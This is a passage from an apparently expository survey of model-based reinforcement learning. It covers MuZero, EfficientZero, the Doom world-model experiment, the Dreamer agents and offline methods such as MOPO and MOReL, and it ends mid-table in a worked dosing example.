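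Suppose a door leads to a left or a right corridor with equal probability, and both corridors have a value of 5. A model that always predicts the left corridor is wrong half the time, but it still gives the correct update because the two values are equal. It is also simpler than the true environment, which makes it useful for an agent with a network of limited capacity.

The set of policies and functions determines how much the model may leave out. If the set contains every policy and every function v, the model can't be simplified at all. It must have the right rewards, because v can be 0 everywhere, and the right probability of reaching each state, because v can be 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. A smaller set allows a simpler model, but the guarantee then covers only the policies and functions in the set.

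### MuZero

The best-known model of this kind is MuZero's, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). It consists of three neural networks. The representation network turns the latest screens into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates its value and how promising each action is.

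To choose a move, the agent builds a tree of possible futures:

1. It computes the hidden state for the current screen, which becomes the root of the tree.
2. Starting at the root, it repeatedly follows the action with the highest value of Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the action's estimated return so far, P is the probability that the prediction network gives it, n is how often the search has tried it from this hidden state, N is the total for all actions there, and c sets the weight of the second term.
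3. When it reaches an untried action, it runs the dynamics network once to add a new hidden state to the tree, and the prediction network estimates the value of that state.
4. It uses the predicted rewards and this value to update Q for every action along the path.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 50 times in Atari, or 800 times in board games, it picks a real action with probability proportional to how often the search tried it from the root.

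The second term in step 2 favours actions that the prediction network recommends, and it shrinks as the search tries them.

For training, the agent takes a stretch of stored play, computes the hidden state at the start and runs the dynamics network for five steps with the actions it really took. At every step, it compares three predictions with three targets. The target for the reward is the real reward. The target for the action probabilities is how often the search tried each action, so the network gradually learns to recommend what the search would find. The target for the value is

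u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν,

where the u's are the next n real rewards and ν is the search's estimate of the value after that. Nothing in this training requires the hidden state to match the real state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had been given the rules. On 57 Atari games, it set a record with a median score of 20.4 times the human level. This took 20 billion frames, more than ten years of continuous play. With 200 million frames, a version that repeatedly redoes the search on its old games using the latest networks reached a median of 7.3, compared with 4.3 for the best model-free method in the comparison.

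Planning helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go. In Go, the trained MuZero performed as well as a search that used the true rules, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, its score rose only slightly with longer searches and stopped rising at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may be less accurate, and that the policy network, which played well by itself, had already learned what the search would add.

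### EfficientZero

With only two hours of play, MuZero does badly. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, trained their own version on Atari 100k and got a median of 0.23, well below the 0.42 of SPR, the best model-free method at the time. Their improved agent, EfficientZero, has three additions:

- *A consistency loss.* The agent trains the predicted hidden state to match the hidden state that the representation network computes from the real next screen. A reward is one number, but a hidden state has hundreds, so each transition teaches the model far more.
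- *A value prefix.* The model predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step. When a Pong player is about to miss the ball, it is easy to see that a point will be lost but hard to tell at exactly which frame.
- *Corrected value targets.* Old rewards reflect the choices of an old, weaker policy. The older the data, the fewer of its rewards the agent uses before it switches to a new search with the current policy.

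EfficientZero reached a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09, and outscored the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. DQN, the original deep Q-learning method, needed 500 times as much data to reach a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96.

The consistency loss was EfficientZero's most important addition. Without it, the median score fell from 1.09 to 0.34. Without the value prefix it fell to 0.55, and without the corrected targets to 0.84. Much of EfficientZero's success therefore comes from predicting more than value equivalence requires. Rewards and values are enough to train a useful model when data is plentiful, but two hours of play provide too few of them.

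*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to robot control, where an action is a list of continuous numbers and the agent cannot try every action. Its search samples a limited set of candidate actions, some from the current policy and some from a flatter version of it that picks unlikely actions more often. The search then divides its simulations among the candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker ones. With 32 simulations per move, it did better than an earlier sampling version of MuZero's search did with 50.

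The second version also changes the value target to the average of all the estimates from a new search with the current policy. This removes the influence of old policies but adds the model's errors. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in this target is bounded by the errors in the predicted states, rewards and values, and warn that an inaccurate model can make the target worse. The agent therefore uses real rewards early in training, when the model is poor, and for recent data, which still reflect the current policy. It uses the search only for older data later in training.

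Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for EfficientZero V2. It still fails on Freeway, scoring 0, while SimPLe scored 20 and the human tester 30. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), the game is difficult because the agent earns a reward only after crossing the whole road, which a random policy almost never does. Until it crosses, the agent has no rewards to learn from.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

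A good score does not show that the model is accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model directly against the true simulator by giving both the same action sequences and comparing the total rewards. The study trained 30 agents on each of two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on Breakout.

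Predictions over one or a few steps were almost exact for action sequences that MuZero was likely to choose, but the error grew with sequence length. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data. The error was also larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. On the two control tasks, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because an agent cannot find a better policy by searching a model that assigns that policy the wrong value.

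He and colleagues next tested how well an agent could plan with the model alone. They replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model and gave every action the same probability P in the search, so the policy network no longer guided it. This unguided search worked on the pole task with the true simulator. With the learned model, it did much worse on that task and failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the policy network's guidance, planning with the learned model outperformed the policy network alone in the two control tasks, though by much less than planning with the true simulator did. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

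Besides saving computation by directing the search to promising moves, MuZero's policy network therefore also keeps the search close to moves that the agent has often made, where the model is accurate. On the pole task, He and colleagues found that guided searches had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. The effect resembles pessimism, but the agent never estimates its uncertainty. The effect also fits the second version of the simulation lemma, whose guarantee covers policies that stay close to the data.

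These experiments cover plain MuZero in three deterministic environments. He et al. warn against extending the results to agents trained with additional losses, which would include EfficientZero, and expect a richer loss to improve generalisation when data are scarce.

### New goals and inspection

In Sutton's maze, the agent could keep its model when the goal moved, because the table recorded where each move led. MuZero's model may not be reusable in this way, because its hidden state needs to contain only what helps to predict rewards, values and good moves in the current task. If the right corridor in the earlier example now contained a prize, a model that always predicted the left corridor would be useless, and learning the new reward would not repair it. A new goal also calls for a new policy, and He and colleagues found the model least reliable for policies unlike the old one. They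 did not test a change of goal, so the conclusion that the model may not carry over is an inference from how MuZero trains it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly states that objective mismatch is often tolerable when the agent has a single task, but that resolving it becomes critical when the environment changes.

The hidden state is also hard to inspect. A person can watch SimPLe's predicted screens and notice that the ball has vanished, but Schrittwieser and colleagues state that MuZero's hidden state has no meaning beyond its use in prediction. Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the screen from the hidden state. It could redraw the current screen whether or not the model was trained with the consistency loss, but it could redraw predicted future screens only with the loss, and then only the basic scene.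 Without the loss, an engineer checking a plan before the agent carried it out could read the predicted scores but could not see the predicted course of the game.

### The best model-free agent and the scores since

Schwarzer and colleagues built a model-free agent, BBF, that also plays at about the human level after two hours. It is a form of Q-learning with a much larger network than usual. Simply enlarging the network of an earlier agent made its performance collapse, so BBF combines several measures that keep a large network trainable on little data:

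- The agent makes eight updates per real step, where DQN made one every four steps.
- After every 40,000 updates, it resets the last layers of the network to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random ones. This counteracts overfitting to early experience.
- After each reset, it first passes credit back over 10 steps and gradually reduces this to 3. Over the same period it raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the effective horizon from 33 steps to 333.
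- It shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update.

BBF's interquartile mean is above 1. One run takes 10 hours on half of a graphics processor, while EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and about 512 CPU cores. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 29 games outside the benchmark. Every method found these games harder, but BBF's design choices generally helped even more than on the benchmark's 26 games, so its success does not seem to come from tuning on those 26.

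The table gives scores with the same two hours of play, calculated from the per-game results that Wang and colleagues list. The last column averages the middle 14 of the 26 games, so a few very high scores do not dominate.

| Agent | Plans or practises in a model | Mean | Median | Middle 14 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | yes | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| MuZero | yes | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| SPR | no | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
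| EfficientZero | yes | 1.94 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| BBF | no | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| EfficientZero V2 | yes | 2.68 | 1.23 | 1.30 |

The results for EfficientZero V2 differ slightly from the averages in the paper, but it ranks first with either set of numbers. BBF beats the original EfficientZero on two of the three measures but has a lower median.

The two families are more alike than they appear in the second column. BBF's network also learns to predict its own hidden representation of future screens, a training task inherited from SPR, and EfficientZero's consistency loss is almost the same task. BBF never uses these predictions to simulate anything, yet it performs substantially worse without this task. He et al. suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the agent a better representation of values and policies, and less by finding better moves through planning. On this view, learning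 to predict the future saves data whether or not the agent plans with the predictions.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved both kinds of agent without overtaking these scores. *DyMoDreamer*, which trains its policy inside a world model, has a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the kind of overly pessimistic model that kept Sutton's agent from finding the shortcut. The method biases the model slightly towards transitions that bring more reward, so that the agent tests whether they happen. This raised the mean of DreamerV3, which also trains its policy inside a world model, from 0.97 to 1.53. Small differences between such scores are weak evidence that one agent is better, because other papers report means of 1.12 and 1.25 for the unmodified DreamerV3.

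In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five copies of the model-free agent BBF and averaged their value estimates. With two updates per real step, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 and took about eight times the computation. A single network of about the same total size scored 0.72. The original BBF had scored above 1 with eight updates per step, but they lacked the compute to run the ensemble at that rate.

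EfficientZero V2, which searches a learned model, still has the highest mean of all these results, followed by the model-free BBF. Mete and colleagues observe that tree-search agents often outperform agents trained in imagination, though tree search takes more computation. They attribute the gap partly to poor exploration by the agents trained in imagination.

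## Agents trained in imagination: Doom and Minecraft

An agent trained in imagination improves its policy on rollouts that its world model generates, then acts in the real environment without planning. SimPLe learned Atari games this way, but it repeatedly collected more data from the real game. An experiment with the video game Doom tested training without this further data collection.

### The Doom experiment

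Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent from three parts:

- V compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a code of 64 numbers, from which it can roughly redraw the frame.
- M is a recurrent neural network. It predicts the next code from the current code, the action and its own hidden state, which serves as a memory. It also predicts whether the agent is about to die.
- C, the controller, chooses the action. It is a linear formula with 1,088 weights, one for each number in the code and in M's hidden state.

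In the task, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stand still. The score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). The task counts as solved if the average over 100 games exceeds 750 steps.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. A random policy survives for about 210 steps, so the recordings amount to about 17 hours of play. They trained V and M on the recordings, then trained C entirely inside M by an evolutionary method. In each generation, this method tests 64 controllers in 16 imagined games each and varies the most successful ones. Ten generations in the real game would have taken 10,240 games, more than were recorded, and a car-racing controller trained by the same method needed about 1,800 generations. But Ha and Schmidhuber never trained a controller in the real Doom game, so they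 did not measure the saving.

In early runs, the controller exploited the imagined game by moving in ways that had effects impossible in the real one. Its movements kept the monsters from firing at all during some games, and could make a fireball vanish as it began to form.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such tricks are easy to find. First, M learned only from random play, so a trained controller soon reaches situations where M's predictions are wrong. Second, the controller receives M's whole hidden state, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory, so it can search for movements that push the hidden state towards a future without fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, concludes that such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

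### Adding randomness to the model

The remedy was to make the imagined game more random. For each number in the next code, M outputs a mixture of five bell curves instead of a single value. The curves can represent separate possibilities, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. To generate the next step, the agent picks one of the curves at random for each number and draws a value from it.

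A setting called the temperature, τ, controls this choice. The agent raises the probability of each curve to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. It also multiplies each curve's variance by τ. If the curve in which a fireball forms has a probability of 10 percent at τ = 1, its probability is 13 percent at τ = 1.15, 1.2 percent at τ = 0.5, and about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1.

The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation between games. The real scores are averages over 100 games.

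| Temperature | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the controller does. The controller gets a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge, and in the real game it does no better than a random policy. This failure is model bias, but the controller doesn't need to exploit anything, because the imagined game is already too easy. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of model exploitation, because the controller has to move in particular ways to make them vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber did not count how often this happened, so the table does not separate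 the effects of the two problems.

A higher temperature reduces both. Fireballs form more often, so the controller has to learn to dodge them. The added randomness also makes tricks less reliable, probably because a trick that needs a precise hidden state fails when every step disturbs that state. ME-TRPO protected its policy in a similar way, by picking one network of its ensemble at random for each prediction.

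Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from. Fireballs change course unpredictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Survival then depends more on luck, so evolution selects good controllers less reliably. At a temperature of 1.30, the score in the real game fell to 753, though the controller also played more safely and its scores varied much less.

Between temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15, the imagined score went from above the real score to below it. The best controller came from a model slightly harder than the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, reports more generally that agents which do well at higher temperatures tend to do better in the normal game.

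Choosing the temperature by imagined score alone would have led to 0.1, which gave the worst real result of the five. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore needed the real game to choose the temperature, though not to train the controller. Five tests of 100 games are easy to run in Doom, but testing a bad policy on a robot can cause damage.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating a cycle in which the agent plays the real game with its latest policy, adds the results to its data, retrains the model and practises in it again. They did not need this for Doom, but it became the usual method in the best-known family of agents trained in imagination.

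### Dreamer's hidden state

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third version in the Dreamer family. According to the paper, the first version handled only continuous control tasks, such as simulated robots, and the second exceeded human performance on Atari games.

Dreamer's world model also predicts codes instead of pixels, but it learns the code and the predictions together. The state of the model has two parts. A recurrent network computes the memory h from the previous memory, code and action. The code z describes the current moment, and the agent can obtain it in two ways:

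- When it has a real observation, an encoder computes the probabilities of possible codes from h and that observation.
- When it imagines, a predictor computes them from h alone.

In both cases the agent then draws z at random. Training moves the two sets of probabilities closer together, mainly by correcting the predictor. It also adjusts the encoder, with a tenth of the weight, to make its codes easier to predict. This alone would encourage a constant code, which is easy to predict but carries no information about the observation. To prevent this, the model must also reconstruct the observation from h and z, and training stops pulling the two sets of probabilities together once they are close enough. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

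DreamerV3 mixes 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the probabilities of both the encoder and the predictor, so the model can never become completely certain. Hafner and colleagues added this to keep training stable, but it also gives every possible code a nonzero probability. In the low-temperature Doom model, by contrast, the fireballs had practically disappeared.

MuZero's hidden state keeps only information that helps predict rewards, values and good moves. Hafner and colleagues tested how much DreamerV3 gains from keeping more information. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reward and value errors or the redrawing error from shaping the hidden state. Performance depended mostly on training the hidden state with the redrawing error. This agrees with the Atari results for EfficientZero, where an extra prediction task made the largest difference.

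### The actor and critic

The agent improves its policy, the actor, on short imagined rollouts. Each starts from the hidden state at a moment of real recorded play and lasts 16 steps. The critic estimates the return from each imagined state, so that the actor can also take account of rewards beyond the end of the rollout. The target for both networks at each imagined state is

R = r + γ[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′],

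where r is the predicted reward, v′ is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state and R′ is the same target computed from that state. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate replaces R′. With λ = 0, the target would use only one predicted reward before relying on the critic. With λ = 1, it would use every predicted reward in the rollout. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95, so in the target for the first state, nearly half the weight falls on the critic's estimate at the end and the rest on its estimates along the way.

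DreamerV3's sixteen-step imagined rollouts cover only 0.8 seconds of Minecraft, where the agent takes 20 steps per second. Such short rollouts limit compounding error, but the critic has to estimate all the rewards that come later, and it learns mostly from the same rollouts. DreamerV3 therefore also trains the critic, at a lower weight, on recorded play with the real rewards, which helps when rewards are hard to predict.

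Two further choices prevent some errors from reaching the policy. DreamerV3 does not differentiate through the world model to train the actor, so the policy does not depend on the accuracy of the model's derivatives. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), which used DreamerV2, explains that errors from the actor and critic do not change the world model either. If they did, training could raise the predicted return by making the model more optimistic.

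The largest difference from the Doom agent is that Dreamer keeps collecting real data with its latest policy while it trains the model, the actor and the critic. When the policy acts on a mistake in the model, the new data therefore reveal the mistake, as in Sutton's blocked maze.

### Fixed settings and the first diamonds

Earlier agents usually needed new settings for each kind of task. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same learning settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. They changed only the amount of training per real step and, in some cases, the size of the network.

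Much of the work lay in handling quantities of very different sizes. For example, DreamerV3 replaces a number x by

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

before predicting it. This turns 1 into 0.7 and 1,000 into 6.9, so a large number no longer dominates training. Differences in scale also contributed to MBPO's failures on some robot tasks. DreamerV3's transformations may help it avoid that problem, though no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

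Minecraft was the hardest test because every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The player must first collect wood, craft tools, mine stone and iron, and build a furnace. DreamerV3 learned without examples of human play. It received a small image and a count of its items, and earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from a log to a diamond.

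All 10 of DreamerV3's training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play. Three model-free methods given the same number of steps never found one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that DreamerV3 still obtained a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes at the end of training. Its average return was 9.1 of the 12 items, compared with 7.1 for the best model-free method.

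The game was also easier than normal Minecraft. Breaking a block usually requires holding down a button for hundreds of steps, which an agent that starts with random actions would practically never do. Hafner and colleagues shortened this to a few steps. The agent could also craft an item with a single action instead of moving objects around the screen with a mouse.

DreamerV3 still needed 100 million real steps in Minecraft, even though it practised on about 500 imagined steps for each real one.

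### A robot that learned to walk

Wu and colleagues tested whether Dreamer could learn on physical robots, without a simulator. One robot had four legs and 12 motors, and received 20 commands per second. It started on its back and had to roll over, stand up and walk. The reward came in stages, first for being upright, then for the position of the hips, shoulders and knees, and finally for moving forward.

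The robot rolled onto its feet within the first 5 minutes. It could stand after about 25 minutes and walk after about an hour, or roughly 72,000 steps. SAC, a model-free method, learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. Wu and colleagues then began knocking the robot over with a pole. Within another 10 minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back up after hard ones.

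Two robot arms learned to move objects between bins from camera images. One arm moved 2.5 objects per minute after 8 hours. The other reached 3.1 per minute after 10 hours, about as fast as a person controlling the same arm. On both arms, the model-free methods learned only to pick up an object and drop it back in the same bin.

The second arm shows how fresh data repairs a model. Wu and colleagues trained the arm at night, and its performance collapsed when the sunrise cast sharp shadows across the scene. After about 5 more hours of training, it performed better than it had at night. Its model had to learn what the scene looked like in daylight, and a policy trained only on the night recordings could not have recovered this way.

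The imagined scenes still contained errors. In one, a stationary orange ball turned green. Dreamer learned the task anyway, perhaps because it earned the same reward for moving a ball of either colour.

These results are weaker evidence that Dreamer saves samples than the contrast with SAC suggests. The walking result comes from a single run. On the simulated walking robots, SAC also needed far more data than improved model-free methods such as REDQ, and Wu and colleagues did not test those. On their fourth robot, a small wheeled one that had to reach a fixed point, a model-free method designed for camera images did about as well as Dreamer. Still, learning to walk from scratch in an hour shows that the method can work with an amount of practice that is feasible on a physical robot, although Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of practice wear out the hardware.

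### Dreamer 4 and its video model

Running a half-trained policy on a robot can be dangerous, even for an hour. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore returned to the Doom experiment's question of whether an agent can learn a task without interacting with the real environment. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to obtain a diamond in Minecraft after learning only from recordings of other players.

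The recordings contain 2,541 hours of video with mouse and keyboard actions, from people OpenAI had paid to play for an earlier project. This is more play than DreamerV3 needed, but Dreamer 4 needed no interaction with the game of its own during training. It also had a harder control problem, because it saw only the screen and had to craft items with the mouse.

Its world model is a video generator with 2 billion parameters. One network compresses each frame into 256 short lists of numbers. Another predicts the compressed next frame from earlier frames and actions. During training, it receives a mixture of a real compressed frame x₁ and random noise x₀,

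(1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

and learns to recover x₁. Here τ is the share of the real frame and has nothing to do with the temperature in Doom. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps.

Ordinary models of this kind often need 64 steps per frame, which is far too slow for training an agent. Dreamer 4's network is also trained to take large steps, each matching the result of two steps half the size, so it needs only four steps per frame. On one graphics processor, the model generates 21 frames per second, slightly faster than the game runs.

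Two techniques limit the growth of errors in long videos. First, the network predicts the clean frame itself, because the more usual target, the direction from the noise to the frame, left small errors that built up from frame to frame. In 20-second videos, this change roughly halved a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video. Second, the network trains on histories with varying amounts of noise. When it generates a video, Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier frames, so that the next prediction depends less on their exact details and is less sensitive to the model's own mistakes. The noise in the Doom experiment instead made the game harder to exploit.

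### Training without touching the game

Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video from the recordings.
2. Hafner and colleagues add a policy, which learns to imitate the players, and a reward model, which learns to recognise when a task is complete. There are 20 tasks, such as mining iron or crafting a pickaxe.
3. The policy practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings, and the reward model decides whether the agent succeeded.

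Several details of these phases guard against a model that predicts success too often. In the second phase, half of the training data consists of clips in which a player completes a task. Hafner and colleagues do not train the video predictions on those clips, because a model trained on too many successes would tend to predict success. The video model also is not given the agent's task, so the agent can influence the predicted future only through its actions. Otherwise the model could learn that players who want iron usually find it, and make iron appear for an agent that wants it.

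In the third phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy from the second phase. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action distributions. The policy therefore tends to stay near human play, where the model has the most data, in line with the second version of the simulation lemma. The agent also learns only from whether an action turned out better or worse than the critic predicted, and ignores the size of the difference. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule so that all tasks would count equally. As a side effect, a model error that makes an action look far better than the critic predicted has no more influence than one that makes it look slightly better.

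### How far each agent got

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 real games of up to 60 minutes. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item. The first column shows VPT, OpenAI's earlier imitation agent, which learned from 270,000 hours of web video. The next three agents also only imitate players, but they learn from the smaller set of recordings. One starts from an untrained network, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and one from Dreamer 4's own world model. The agent in the last column also practices in imagination.

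| Item | VPT | Imitation, untrained network | Imitation, Gemma 3 | Imitation, world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
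| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond (final goal) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 7 of the 1,000 games, and the other agents found none. With so few successes, the exact rate is uncertain. The iron pickaxe results are stronger evidence that practice in imagination helped, because the success rate rose from 16.9 to 29.0 percent. When the agent succeeded, it also made the iron pickaxe faster, in 13.3 minutes on average compared with 17.0 before this practice. Results for the easy early items hardly changed.

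The world model helped even before the agent practised in it. Imitation learning produced an iron pickaxe in 0.6 percent of games when it started from an untrained network, and in 16.9 percent when it started from the world model. That gain is larger than the one from practice in imagination. Learning to predict video evidently gave the agent a useful representation of the game, much as prediction tasks helped the Atari agents that never planned.

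The comparison with VPT needs some caution because all the other agents in the table received instructions for one task after another, such as collecting logs and then making planks, while VPT received none. The agent trained from scratch by imitation made a stone pickaxe in 53.8 percent of games with instructions, but in only 8.8 percent without them. The instructions also spared Dreamer 4 from having to work out the route to a diamond itself.

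### What the video model gets wrong

To check the model directly, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, including building a wall and riding a boat. The player could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. After the player had placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add large structures that nobody had built. A policy trained in such a model could learn to expect a wall to be completed after it places only a few blocks.

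Hafner and colleagues state that their model is still far from a full copy of the game. It can use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so it may lose information about what lies behind the player. Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. This matters for crafting, which requires the right items. If an imagined log turned into iron, the agent would be rewarded for iron it had not collected.

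Unlike the Doom table, the paper does not compare the agent's success in imagination with its success in the real game, so it is unclear how much the policy exploited these errors. The policy may also find imagined scenes that the reward model wrongly scores as successes.

The model needed few recordings with known actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. With actions for 100 hours, the model closed 85 percent of the gap between a model trained with no actions and one trained with all of them on one measure of how accurately it predicted the effects of actions, and 100 percent on another. The test covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, so it provides little evidence about long rollouts. But if the result holds more widely, an agent could learn most of its model from ordinary video, which is far easier to collect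 than a robot's own experience.

### Four ways to meet model error

| System | Real data | Imagined rollouts | New real data during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom agent | 10,000 random games | whole games of up to 2,100 steps | none |
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | 100 million steps of its own play | 16 steps from recorded states | continuous |
| DayDreamer, walking | about 72,000 steps of its own practice | 16 steps from recorded states | continuous |
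| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of human play | start from recorded play | none |

Adding noise is the easiest remedy, since it requires changing only one setting and no new training data. But it makes the whole imagined game harder, including the parts that the model predicts well. An explicit penalty for uncertainty can instead apply only where the model lacks data.

Fresh data corrects the errors that the policy relies on, because the policy leads the agent to them. But the agent has to make each mistake in reality at least once, which for the walking robot meant falling over. Fresh data also does less to correct pessimistic errors, like the one that hid the shortcut from Sutton's agent.

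Short rollouts keep the agent close to real states, but they do not remove errors that appear immediately. In Doom, 16 steps last slightly less than half a second, which may be long enough for a fireball to vanish from the model's predictions.

A larger model trained on more data makes fewer errors of every kind, and Dreamer 4 shows that this can be enough for an agent to improve on its teachers without practicing in the real game. However, Dreamer 4 also keeps its policy close to human play, and Hafner and colleagues did not test the agent without that restriction, so it is unknown how much scale alone contributes. They suggest adding "small amounts of corrective online data" as one possible next step, which would bring back the remedy that earlier Dreamer agents relied on.

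## Learning from a fixed dataset

Hafner and colleagues chose to train Dreamer 4 from recordings alone, but in medicine and driving there may be no alternative. A hospital cannot try out random doses on patients, and a half-trained driving policy could kill someone, yet both fields have large archives of past decisions. Learning from such an archive without new trials is called offline reinforcement learning. The archived decisions come from a behaviour policy, such as the habits of the doctors or drivers, and the agent has to find a better policy.

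Model errors do the most harm when the dataset is fixed, because the agent can't act in the environment to collect the data that would correct an overly optimistic model.

### What real trials correct

To measure how much this feedback matters, Chen, Shi and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in the usual way on 31 simulated tasks and saved all its data (*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, 2025). They then trained new copies on the saved data alone. Some copies received the same batches in the same order as the original agent, so they differed from it only in their random starting weights.

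The offline copies generally did worse. In a small maze, only the original agent reached the goal. The places along its final path appeared in the data a median of 650 times, compared with 37 times for those along the path of the copy trained on the same batches. Chen and colleagues explain that the original agent kept collecting data wherever its policy went, including places that its model overrated, and that this data corrected the model's mistakes. A copy with different starting weights makes different mistakes, which the saved data don't correct.

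Giving the copies the original agent's world model throughout training did not fully close the gap, so the policy also contributed to it. Adding new real trials equal to about 6 percent of the dataset restored performance. Data from an agent that explored widely also helped, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough.

### Two forms of pessimism

When an agent can try actions and learn from the results, designers often make it optimistic about those it has not tried. Luo and colleagues describe R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes an action earns the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it often enough to estimate its actual reward. With a fixed dataset, the same optimism would lead the agent to choose the actions with the least data, so *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends pessimism instead.

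Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, did this by changing the reward in MBPO, the method that trains a policy on short model rollouts from recorded states. The agent maximises

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. For known pairs, the agent uses the model unchanged. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and κ is 1, entering HALT is as bad as the worst possible future.

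Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO's policy can take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states, which MOReL does not allow.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's records cover thousands of patients who received a standard dose of a drug but only three who received a high dose. The agent trains five networks to predict each patient's recovery on a scale from 0 to 1. The true recovery averages are 0.60 for the standard dose and 0.30 for the high dose. For simplicity, let u be the standard deviation of the five predictions.

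| | Standard dose | High dose |
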